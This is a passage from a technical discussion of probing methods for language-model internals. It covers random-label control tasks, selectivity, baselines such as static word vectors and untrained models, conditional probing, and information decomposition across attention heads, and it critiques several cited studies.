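The probe's accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word can often guess the tag. Words are easier to recognise in the first layer because it is closer to the input, and this alone could explain the higher accuracy. The probe is also hardly more accurate on the second layer than on untrained layers, but it seems to rely less on recognising words when it uses the second layer.

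The reversal doesn't prove that the second layer holds more grammatical information, and Hewitt and Liang present it only as an alternative explanation. The same problem can arise when researchers compare attention layers. If the same people appear in both the training and test data, a probe for occupation may score highest on the layer that best distinguishes individuals, even if another layer groups them better by occupation.

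### The control for entities

For entities, the random label belongs to a person instead of a word. In the invented example, the researcher now needs several sentences about each of the 3,200 training people, say ten, none of which states the person's occupation. The researcher randomly assigns each person one occupation, with 400 people per occupation, so Edda Marlow might be a "painter" in all ten of her sentences. The researcher trains the probe on eight sentences per person and tests it on the other two.

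The choice of names affects how hard the task is. If all ten sentences use "Edda Marlow", the probe only has to recognise that name. If the test sentences use "Dr Marlow" instead, the probe can succeed only when the vectors for the two names are similar.

A second design trains on the same people but tests on the 400 people set aside for testing, who also get random occupations. The table compares the two designs for linear probes on two vectors, with invented scores:

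| Vector | Test set | Real occupations | Random occupations | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head output, 128 numbers | New sentences, same people | 69% | 22% | 47 |
| Layer attention output, 4,096 numbers | New sentences, same people | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| One head output, 128 numbers | New people | 60% | 12.5% | 47.5 |
| Layer attention output, 4,096 numbers | New people | 60% | 12.5% | 47.5 |

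The probes differ greatly on the control task when tested on new sentences about the same people. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit any labelling of 3,200 people, and it scores below 100% here only because a person's vector changes from sentence to sentence. A linear probe with 128 inputs can memorise much less. A rough calculation suggests that it could fit only about a quarter of the random labels if each person had one fixed random vector.

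The 96% for the layer attention output is therefore weak evidence that the vectors carry occupations, since the probe could have reached 90% just by recognising people. But it would be wrong to conclude that only 6 points come from the vectors. These scores assume that a general rule gives the right occupation for 60% of people, and that memorising fixes 90% of the remaining errors:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96

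The rule accounts for 60 points, but selectivity is only 6, because memorising adds little where the rule already works.

### Why new people make the control uninformative

Both probes score 12.5% on the random occupations of new people, although one can memorise every training label and the other can't. A new person's random occupation is unrelated to anything the probe has seen, so any probe will be right one time in eight on average.

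Hewitt and Liang note the general limit in their paper. If a share f of the test items also occurred in training, and there are K equally likely labels, the best possible expected accuracy on the control task is

f + (1 − f) / K

With eight occupations, the limit on control accuracy is 100% if all the test people are familiar, 56% if half are, and 12.5% if none are. In the last case the limit equals chance, so the control score will be at chance whatever the probe's capacity.

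The items that carry the random labels have to recur. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to track 12 properties, such as part of speech and type of named entity, over the training of two Pythia models. They gave each word its own random label for properties of single words, and each pair or triple of tokens its own for statistics about pairs or triples. Triples recur much less often than single words, so a low control score for triples is weaker evidence that a probe can't memorise.

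Some descriptions of the method leave this condition out. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. A researcher who follows that definition and also uses an entity-disjoint split will always get a reassuring result.

When the training and test sets share no entities, memorising labels doesn't help a probe on the test set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) omits control tasks for this reason. Its linear probes predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

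A probe can still learn a general rule from its training examples, such as how to work out a letter count from other information about spelling. For occupations, the rule might be that certain kinds of names are common among footballers. Neither control design detects this, because random labels have no rule to learn.

Random labels on new people can still reveal mistakes in the procedure, since a score well above chance may mean that some people are in both the training and test sets. Repeating the control also shows how much scores vary by chance. With 400 test people and eight occupations, the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points. If there is only one sentence per person, the researcher can measure the probe's capacity by counting how many random labels it fits in the training set.

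### Random-label controls in recent studies

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tested whether a reasoning model has settled on an answer before its written reasoning reveals it. Their attention probe, which combines the vectors of many tokens, predicted which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would choose. It was right 87.98% of the time, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe on single tokens. An identical attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. They took this as a sign that the real probe reads out information already in the model and doesn't do extra computation.

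But the test consisted of 528 questions held out from training, so any probe would have scored about 25% on random labels. The 28.24% is also the best layer's result, so a few points above chance is unsurprising. The control therefore doesn't support their conclusion about the probe. The 87.98% is still good evidence that the probe found a pattern that holds for new questions. To measure memorising, they could have assigned each question one random letter, then trained the probe on some of the model's responses to that question and tested it on others.

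The problem is clearer in *Cosine Misleads*, in which Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied five versions of a model that processes images and text and generates intermediate vectors before it answers. They fitted linear probes to predict the correct answer, one of four letters, at two places: the state from which the model writes its answer, and the intermediate vector it feeds back into itself. For the control, they gave each question a random letter. Selectivity was above 25 points at the answer state in all five versions, and they concluded that the result was not an artefact of the type of probe.

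The experiment used 191 questions and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth serves once as the test set. Each probe trained on about 153 questions, with vectors of 2,048 numbers. A linear probe of that size has enough weights to fit any labelling of the training questions, but the control couldn't reveal this because the test questions were always new.

The control labels also had the wrong frequencies. Zhang and colleagues drew the four letters with equal probability, but the real answers were split 71, 70, 27 and 23. Always choosing the most common letter would therefore be right 37% of the time, not 25%. The real probes at the answer state scored between 48.7% and 69.1%, 12 to 32 points above that baseline. At the intermediate vector, four of the five probes scored below 37%, which is better evidence than the control that this vector carries little information about the answer.

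With so few questions, a single set of random labels is also unreliable. The reported figures imply that control accuracy was below 23.7% for one probe and above 31.9% for another, although both should have been near 25%.

Jiang (2026) ran a better control of this kind in *Refit the Probe*, a paper mainly about whether deleting what a probe reads affects a model. One task was to track how deeply brackets are nested at each position of a sequence. For the control, Jiang swapped whole series of labels between sequences, so each position kept its usual range of depths but the labels no longer matched the actual brackets. Over ten shuffles and three trained models, average control accuracy stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

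Jiang also split the data by sequence, so memorising could not have raised the control score. The control instead shows how much a probe can gain just from knowing the position. The control score was 24%, whereas guessing at random among the 11 possible depths would be right 9% of the time.

The controls in the two studies reveal little about probe capacity. Jiang's linear probes took 128 numbers as input and trained on up to 64,000 positions, so they could memorise only a small fraction of random labels, whereas the probes Zhang and colleagues used could memorise all of them. Yet both controls scored near chance.

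*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses another variant, which shuffles the training labels but keeps the true labels for testing. This can only check whether the score depends on the correct pairing of labels and vectors. It can't measure capacity, however the data is split, because a probe that memorised every shuffled label would still do no better than chance against the true labels, even on the examples it trained on.

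#### Cities and countries

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, applied a random-label control to entities. They probed vectors for 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories from older models such as BERT and GPT-2, training the probes on a random 80% of the data. In one task, a probe with a hidden layer predicted whether two countries share a border. Accuracy was 81 to 87% on the real labels and 49 to 52% on shuffled labels.

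A country can appear in many pairs, so the probe could learn that Iceland has no land borders and then be right about every new pair that includes it. Shuffling the labels of pairs destroys this pattern, so that control can't show how much the pattern helped the probe. A better control would assign the countries to random places on the map, so that France might get all of Peru's borders. Each country would then have a consistent but false set of neighbours, and a probe could again benefit from memorising facts about individual countries.

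In another task, they predicted the coordinates of cities and measured the error in kilometres. Instead of subtracting, they used a ratio:

error reduction = 1 − (error on real labels / error on shuffled labels)

For BERT's city vectors, this gave the better score to the worse probe:

| Probe | Error, real labels | Error, shuffled labels | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,780 km | 6,920 km | 0.454 |
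| One hidden layer | 4,195 km | 8,057 km | 0.479 |

The probe with a hidden layer makes larger errors than the one without on the real task but does even worse on shuffled labels, probably because it fits them too closely and then makes extreme predictions for new cities. The same reversal occurred for all five language models, though not for the older static word vectors. With new entities, the control can therefore make a probe look better because it overfits. Comparing both probes with the same fixed guess, such as the average location, avoids this problem.

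### Does control accuracy measure the probe or the vectors?

Even with familiar words or people, control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) made this objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that trains a short series of vectors to place before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. They tested all three on real parts of speech and on one random tag per word, and then repeated everything with GPT-2's weights set to random values:

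| Method | GPT-2 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| Probe with hidden layer | Trained | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Prompting | Untrained | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| Probe with hidden layer | Untrained | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Linear probe | Untrained | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

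Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on what the probe can learn. When the model was untrained, control accuracy fell by 24 points for the probe with a hidden layer and by 13 points for the linear probe. It should have stayed the same if it measured only what the probe can learn.

They are right, but control accuracy doesn't always fall in an untrained model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment it rose, from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 75.7% on the untrained layers. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so words remained easy to recognise, while Li and colleagues randomised the whole model. Li and colleagues also trained each probe for only one pass over the data, so part of the drop they found may reflect slow learning.

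Both results make sense if a probe can succeed on a control task only when the vectors let it recognise each word and it has enough capacity to store the random tags. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task. This is true of the link between words and tags, but the probe has to get each word's identity from the vector, and Hewitt and Liang also describe accuracy as depending on both the vectors and the probe.

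Selectivity is still useful because it compares two tasks on the same vectors. In the trained GPT-2, the ordinary probes do 24 and 41 points better on real tags than on random ones, compared with only 2 and 3 points in the untrained model. The larger differences in the trained model show that its vectors contain more than word identity.

Selectivity is less reliable for ranking methods. Prompting has the lowest selectivity in the trained model, but in the untrained one it barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which gives 12.58%. Li and colleagues see this near-baseline result as evidence that prompting learns little by itself. But prompting works through the model's own layers, so it may fail in an untrained model and still be able to memorise in a trained one, as its 74.48% accuracy on random tags suggests.

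#### What selectivity says about entities

For entities, the objection means that low selectivity can have opposite causes. Suppose an attention layer's output identifies every person but contains nothing about their occupations. With enough capacity, a linear probe would score close to 100% on both real and random occupations for people in its training set, so selectivity would be near zero. If the output also contained occupations, both scores would still be close to 100% and selectivity near zero. Testing the probe on new people separates the two cases, because it would do no better than chance in the first and well in the second.

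High selectivity is more informative. If a probe labels 69% of familiar people correctly with real occupations but only 22% with random ones, it can't be getting most of its score by recognising individuals. It must be using some pattern shared by people with the same occupation, although that pattern may come from their names.

If the target is identity, high control accuracy also shows that the vectors carry information about who the person is. A probe can give Edda Marlow the right random label in a new sentence only if her vectors there resemble her earlier ones and differ from those of people with other labels. Low control accuracy is harder to interpret, because the vectors may not identify people or the probe may be too small to store the labels.

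Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should estimate total information, and on that view it is not a problem if the probe memorises. The control task matters to researchers who want to know whether the model groups people by occupation.

### Controls aimed at one shortcut

A control can be useful with new people if its labels keep a pattern that also applies to them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Insertion works more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

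The paper uses two controls to check whether the probes rely only on position. One gives all states at the same position a single random label, and so measures how well a probe can use position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which states are labeled as successes. The real probes had a higher ROC-AUC than this second control in all 50 cases, so they must detect something besides position. The average difference was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

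In the invented example, the researcher could shuffle occupations among people from the same country, separately within the training and test sets. This keeps each country's proportions of footballers and physicists but breaks the link between individuals and their occupations. Suppose a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores 20% on new people, compared with 60% for the real occupations and 12.5% for guessing. Country then accounts for some of what the probe can predict, but it can't explain most of the 60%. The researcher would need a separate shuffle for each other shortcut, such as period or sex.

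## Baselines: what the name alone gives away

A baseline can test several shortcuts together, while shuffling occupations within countries tests one at a time. The researcher keeps the same people, labels and split, but gives the probe a simpler input than the model's vectors, such as the letters of the name. In the invented example, the probe on one head output labels 60% of new people correctly. If a probe on the letters alone also reached 60%, the score would be no reason to think the head carries anything about these people beyond what their names suggest.

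### Six baselines and what each rules out

The table lists six baselines in the order in which to run them, with invented scores for the 400 test people.

| Baseline | Input to the probe | False explanation it can rule out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | Nothing | The probe only learned how common each occupation is | 12.5% |
| Name length and spelling | Short letter sequences, number of tokens | Spelling hints at country, period or sex | 18% |
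| Static word vectors | Average of fixed vectors for the words in the name | The words in the name usually appear in texts about certain occupations | 28% |
| Layer-0 embeddings | Average of the model's input vectors for the name's tokens | The information was in the model's input before any layer processed it | 27% |
| Untrained model | The same head output with random weights | The architecture makes names easy to tell apart without any training | 17% |
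| Group membership | True country, century and sex | The probe only sorts people into groups with different typical jobs | 31% |

The first three baselines need no access to the model. If one of them matches the head output's score, that score has a simpler explanation. The comparison is fair only if every baseline gets the same data split and equally careful tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, treats four baselines this way: sequences of two to four characters, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and averaged input embeddings.

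With eight equally common occupations, always choosing the most frequent label is no better than guessing at random. If half of the people were politicians, this strategy would score 50%. *Probing with Noise* (2022) estimates this baseline by training the probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only how common each label is. The paper averages 50 runs because the score changes with the random vectors and the probe's starting weights.

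Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that BERT often guessed facts from the spelling of names. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The researchers then removed questions whose answer appears in the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and questions where BERT associated part of a person's name with the right answer. This lowered the smaller BERT model's accuracy from 29.2% to 20.2%. When they replaced each name with a vector for the entity, removing the same questions lowered accuracy only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

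The same filter would make a probe's test stricter by limiting it to people whose names don't hint at the answer. It would also shrink the test set. The filter for people's names removed 58% of the questions about native language.

Static word embeddings assign each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. The average of these vectors over a name can contain information about the person. For example, the vector for "Einstein" reflects many sentences about physics, a lot of them about Albert Einstein. A head output that only matches this baseline may therefore carry information about the entity, but no more than word statistics already provide.

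A probe's score can look less impressive next to a baseline built from the words alone. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on a model's eleventh layer was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description conveyed. Guessing would give 10%, and a control with shuffled labels gave 10.6%. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings reached 54.5%. The eleventh-layer probe beat the shuffled control by 53 points, but the model's layers added only about 9. The same problem arises when probing for people's occupations if each person appears in a different sentence, because the other words may give away the occupation. The baseline then has to include the whole sentence, whereas the name is enough if every name appears in the same neutral sentence.

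#### Untrained models

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that probes can decode a significant amount of information even from random features. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with entirely random weights and fitted a probe that predicted better than chance whether each review was positive. The paper warns that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

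An "untrained" model can have random weights throughout, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, or only in the layers above the word vectors, as in Hewitt and Liang's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting a single block or using a partly trained version of the model.

For attention outputs, randomly resetting only the head under study gives a baseline that is hard to beat. The head's random value matrix still takes its input from a residual stream computed by trained layers, and 128 random mixtures of that stream's 4,096 numbers can keep much of what a linear probe needs. If the trained head scores no higher than the random one, the occupation was already easy to read at the tokens the head attends to, and the result is no evidence that training specialised this head in passing it on.

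#### Groups

The group baseline gives the probe each person's true country, century and sex. The name often doesn't reveal these, so a model whose vectors contain Edda Marlow's country may well have learned it in training. Her country is information about her, but a vector that contains nothing else about her predicts her occupation only as well as her country does. If the data lack nationalities, a classifier such as *NameBERT* (2026) can guess them from the names. The baseline then measures what the name suggests about the group, which may be less than what the model learned in training.

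For some targets, the relevant group is a level of fame, which is why Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with page views.

### Predicting places and dates from static word vectors

The most thorough use of these baselines on entities is in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), which re-examined data that Gurnee and Tegmark released in 2024. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that linear probes on Llama-2 models can predict where places are and when historical figures lived. Many readers took this as evidence that language models build an internal map and timeline. Barenholtz asked how much of the probes' predictive accuracy static vectors could reproduce.

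The data cover 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz kept the original split between training and test entities and the same type of probe, a regularised linear regression. The score is R², the share of variation explained.

Averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, depending on which of three published sets of vectors Barenholtz used. Llama-2 7B reached 0.88 on both latitude and longitude and 0.78 on year of death. Word statistics therefore achieve more than half of the model's score in most cases, though the model still scores much higher.

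Part of the gap could come from ambiguous names such as "Georgia", which have the same averaged word vector whichever entity they refer to. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The table compares all methods on the test entities that have one:

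| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
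| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 7B at predicting year of death. At predicting coordinates, they match Pythia 2.8B in R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two methods can have the same R² even if one is much more precise for a typical place. A claim that a baseline "matches" a model should therefore rest on more than one measure.

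Barenholtz also examined which words make prediction possible. The vectors of places further east tend to be closer to words in British spelling, such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of places further west tend to be closer to the names of American universities, though none of these words states a location.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate a model's contribution. At layer 0, Llama-2 7B's vector for the last token of a figure's name gives an R² of 0.31 on year of death, but averaging the layer-0 vectors over the whole name gives 0.52. The model's later layers seem to add 0.47 over the last token alone, but they add only 0.26 over the average.

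#### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz then tested how much of the model's score comes from placing each entity in the right group. A predictor that is given a place's true country, and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places, reaches an R² of 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude. A predictor given only the century of a figure's death reaches 1.00 after rounding, because the data span nearly 2,800 years. Barenholtz calls these predictors oracles because they use the true group.

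The oracles show that a probe can reach a very high R² without ordering anything correctly within a country or century. Within countries, Llama-2 7B's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35 and longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method in this comparison had a correlation above 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the model's advantage over word vectors comes mostly from sorting entities into the right country or century, which richer word associations could also achieve.

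Another of Barenholtz's tests weakens this conclusion somewhat. When Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country, R² fell to 0.01 or less. But a new probe, fitted to the remainder, ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2 7B's vectors therefore contain more detail about location than the first probe used. That probe minimised the total squared error, most of which comes from differences between countries, so using the finer detail would have reduced the error only a little. Also removing the part that GloVe could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so much of the detail isn't linearly available from GloVe's word vectors.

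A random split tests a probe only on new places from familiar countries. Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn, and every method failed. R² on latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2 7B, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. A negative R² means that the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without places in the Americas must extrapolate to longitudes that are rare in its training data. The failure shows that the probe's rule doesn't extend to new continents, but it doesn't prove that the model has no map.

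When Barenholtz held out periods of history, the language models did better, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 7B and 0.11 for Pythia 2.8B. GloVe, the other word vectors in this test and the entity vectors all had negative R² values.

Barenholtz points out that the entity vectors have an unfair advantage. Each vector is already matched to the correct entity, whereas a language model must infer the entity from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the data. Their scores show that fixed associations are enough once the identity is known, but not that a language model relies on such associations. Entities without a vector were also harder for every method. The largest language model in the study was Llama-2 7B.

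Liétard and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. Static vectors from Word2Vec predicted shared borders with 84.9% accuracy, about as well as the five language models did.

#### What carries over to attention outputs

Barenholtz read the residual stream at the last token of each name, with no other text in the prompt. The scores for the static vectors don't depend on this choice, so they are an equally valid baseline for a head output, as long as the researcher uses the same entities, split and type of probe.

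The model's scores don't apply to a single head's output in the same way. By layer 24, which Barenholtz used for the main Llama-2 7B results, the residual stream contains the summed outputs of many attention and MLP layers. A single head's output could easily score lower than the static vectors and still contain information they lack.

The comparison should also account for width, because the static vectors have 300 numbers and Llama-2 7B's residual stream has 4,096. When Barenholtz compressed the model's vectors to 300 numbers, R² fell by no more than 0.02. For a head output of 128 numbers, the researcher should also try static vectors compressed to 128.

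Attention outputs allow one more baseline. The researcher can apply the head's attention weights to the layer-0 embeddings e(j) instead of the value vectors:

b(t) = Σ_j a(t, j) e(j)

This vector contains what the head would collect if no earlier layer had processed the tokens. If it predicts occupation as well as the real head output does, we have no evidence that the earlier layers made the occupation easier to read, though they may have helped set the attention weights.

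### A retention ratio near 100%

A missing baseline is harder to notice when a study compares two of the model's own vectors. *Through the Bottleneck*, from July 2026, examined multi-head latent attention, a design that saves memory by having each layer compute its keys and values from a short compressed vector. The model it studied had 114 million parameters, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a compressed vector of 128. The last stage of its training used simple children's stories.

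The study trained linear probes on both vectors and divided one accuracy by the other:

retention = accuracy from the compressed vector / accuracy from the residual stream

These are some of the results at layer 12:

| Label | Compressed vector | Residual stream | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token a character? | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
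| Position in the text, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% | 58.3% |

For characters, retention was between 99.0% and 100.3% at all eight layers tested, starting at layer 0. The paper concludes that the compressed vector preserves entity identity.

The paper doesn't explain how it labelled tokens as characters or report how often the most common answer is right. Most tokens in a story are not characters, and the published figures can't rule out a probe that always answers "no". If 4.5% of tokens were characters, such a probe would score 95.5% on any vector, even a random one, and retention would be exactly 100%.

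The flat curve across layers is also a reason for caution. At layer 0, the compressed vector depends only on the token itself, because no attention has taken place yet. A probe only needs to learn which tokens are names to identify characters there. The stories have a small vocabulary, so the same names probably appear in both the training and validation data, and the paper acknowledges that the simple stories may inflate the scores.

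At layer 20, retention for the token's identity dropped to 35.2%, while retention for characters stayed at 99% or more. A probe that ignores its input would produce this pattern, and so would a vector that no longer distinguishes individual words but still separates names from everything else.

Even with a good baseline, the label would not measure identity, because it is the same for every character in every story. A probe could score perfectly on vectors that don't distinguish any two characters.

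Subtracting the baseline m from both accuracies gives a more useful ratio:

corrected retention = (accuracy from compressed vector − m) / (accuracy from residual stream − m)

The passages were 128 tokens long, so if positions were grouped into 16 equal bins, m would be 6.25%. The corrected retention would then be (21.7 − 6.25) / (37.2 − 6.25), or 50%. By this measure, the compressed vector keeps half of the residual stream's advantage over guessing, although the paper describes position as nearly discarded. The paper warns that the ratio is misleading when the residual stream scores poorly, and recommends looking at the absolute accuracies.

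For characters, m is unknown and makes a large difference to the corrected retention. Suppose the residual stream scores 95.5% at a layer where retention is 99.0%, so the compressed vector scores 94.545%. The corrected retention is then 94% if m is 80%, but only 36% if m is 94%. At layer 12, where the two accuracies are equal, the corrected retention is 100% for any m below 95.5% and undefined at 95.5%.

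The reported ratio therefore supports only the claim that compression hardly changed how accurately a linear probe answered this yes-or-no question. To test whether the compressed vector preserves identity, one could label each token with the character it refers to and test the probe on new mentions, including pronouns, which don't reveal the character's name.

### Why subtracting a baseline gives no bound

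Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's doesn't give a lower bound on how much information the head adds to the word vectors. In the invented example, a probe on the head output leaves 1.2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty about occupation, so the output carries at least 1.8 bits. Suppose a probe on the averaged word vectors leaves 2.5 bits, so they carry at least 0.5. The difference is 1.3 bits, but the head may add less than that, because the word vectors may carry more than 0.5 bits.

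Each estimate is a lower bound, and the true values can exceed them by different amounts. Let B be the baseline vector and R the head output. As before, H_q is a probe's cross-entropy, and it exceeds the true uncertainty by a KL divergence. Subtracting the two gives

H_q(Z|B) − H_q(Z|R) = [H(Z|B) − H(Z|R)] + KL_B − KL_R

The term in square brackets is the true difference. The rest is the error, which is positive if the baseline's probe fits worse than the head's probe and negative if it fits better. Pimentel and colleagues derived this error and noted that the estimated difference can be negative, even though the true difference is never negative when the baseline is computed from the vector itself. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that selectivity has an error of the same form when measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy.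 Neither KL term can be calculated, because both depend on the unknown true probabilities.

The invented estimates are compatible with all of these true values:

| | Head output | Word vectors | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large error in the baseline's probe | 1.9 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Large error in the head's probe | 2.8 bits | 0.6 bits | 2.2 bits |
| Both vectors identify every person | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

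The last row is the right one for measuring total information, since every person has a unique name. The 1.3 bits can only estimate a difference in usable information. Here too the subtraction gives no bound, because a probe fitted on 3,200 people does worse than the best possible linear probe. This shortfall is likely to be larger for the 300-dimensional word vectors than for the 128-dimensional head output, which would exaggerate the head's advantage.

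The difference is often small or negative. When Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech in eleven languages, BERT gave a higher estimate than the baseline in only five.

### Conditional probing

Subtraction has a second problem. Even if both amounts were known exactly, a difference of 0 would not show whether the head adds anything to what the name gives away. Suppose three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of eight equally likely occupations, and the word vectors determine the answer to only the first. If the head output determines the answer to only the second, each carries 1 bit and the difference is 0, although the head adds a full bit. If the head output instead determines the answer to only the first, the difference is still 0, but the head adds nothing.

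Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, separate these cases by giving the probe both vectors at once. The procedure is:

1. Join the baseline and the model's vector into one longer vector, [B; R], and fit a probe to it.
2. Fit a second probe to [B; 0], where zeros replace the model's vector.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.

If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the result estimates the usable information that R adds to B:

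I_V(R→Z | B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B, R)

In the example with the three questions, this gives 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second. For the invented head, suppose the probe on both vectors leaves 1.1 bits of uncertainty. The head then adds 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4 bits. This is 0.1 bits more than subtraction gives, because the word vectors contain 0.1 bits that a linear probe can't get from the head output alone.

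The true conditional value can't be negative, since a linear probe can always give the model's vector a weight of zero. It also can't be smaller than the true value from subtraction, since the probe could ignore the baseline instead. Estimates can break both limits. For predicting sentiment from ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.18 bits by subtraction and 0.17 by conditional probing. The conditional value must be lower because of estimation error.

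The result of conditional probing is still the difference between two estimates, so it isn't a bound. A poorly fitted baseline will make the model's vector look better than it is. The researcher should tune the baseline's probe as carefully as the probe that also sees the vector, and repeat both with fewer people in the training set to see whether the gain is stable.

Conditional probing changed some of the conclusions that Hewitt and colleagues drew about layers. For parts of speech, subtracting the score of ELMo's input word vectors left 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already present in the input embeddings fades. For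 named-entity labels, conditioning did not change the trend across RoBERTa's layers.

Barenholtz's results allow a similar calculation for real entities. A probe on GloVe vectors alone had an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A probe on both the GloVe vectors and Llama-2 7B's vectors scored about 0.88 on each coordinate, at most 0.01 higher than a probe on Llama's vectors alone. Llama's vectors therefore add about 0.41 and 0.35 to GloVe's R². Subtracting GloVe's score from Llama's gives nearly the same result, because the residual stream already contains almost everything in GloVe that helps the probe.

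A single head's output is less likely to contain everything useful in the baseline. A head might pass on a person's field of work but not the parts of the name that suggest a country, and subtraction would then understate what the head adds. For entity probes, the baseline vector B can combine several of the simpler inputs, such as averaged word vectors, spelling features, and codes for country and century, so that only information none of them provides counts as the head's contribution.

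## Combining measurements from many heads

Conditional probing measures what a head adds to the information in the name. Several of the 1,024 heads may also duplicate each other by carrying the same fact about Edda Marlow. A researcher who wants one number for the whole model has to combine their measurements, and different ways of combining them can give very different results.

### Why information from separate heads does not add up

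If each of the 1,024 heads in the invented model carried 1.8 bits about occupation, the sum would be 1,843 bits. Eight equally common occupations have only 3 bits of entropy, so much of the information in different heads would have to be the same.

A sum can also be too low. Take a yes-or-no label with equally common answers, which has 1 bit of entropy, and two heads that each output a single number:

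| | Head A | Head B | A alone | B alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | +1 for yes, −1 for no | Same as A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Exclusive or | +1 or −1 at random | Same as A for yes, opposite of A for no | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The exclusive-or case is the earlier two-sign example with the signs split across two heads, so a linear probe would find nothing even if it read both heads.

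Williams and Beer proposed a general way to describe such cases in 2010, called partial information decomposition. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out its four parts, none of which can be negative: redundant information, which either source provides alone, information unique to each source, and synergistic information, which only the two together provide. For a label Z and heads A and B,

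I(Z; A) = redundant + unique to A
I(Z; B) = redundant + unique to B
I(Z; A, B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Subtracting the last line from the sum of the other two gives the error from adding:

I(Z; A) + I(Z; B) − I(Z; A, B) = redundant − synergistic

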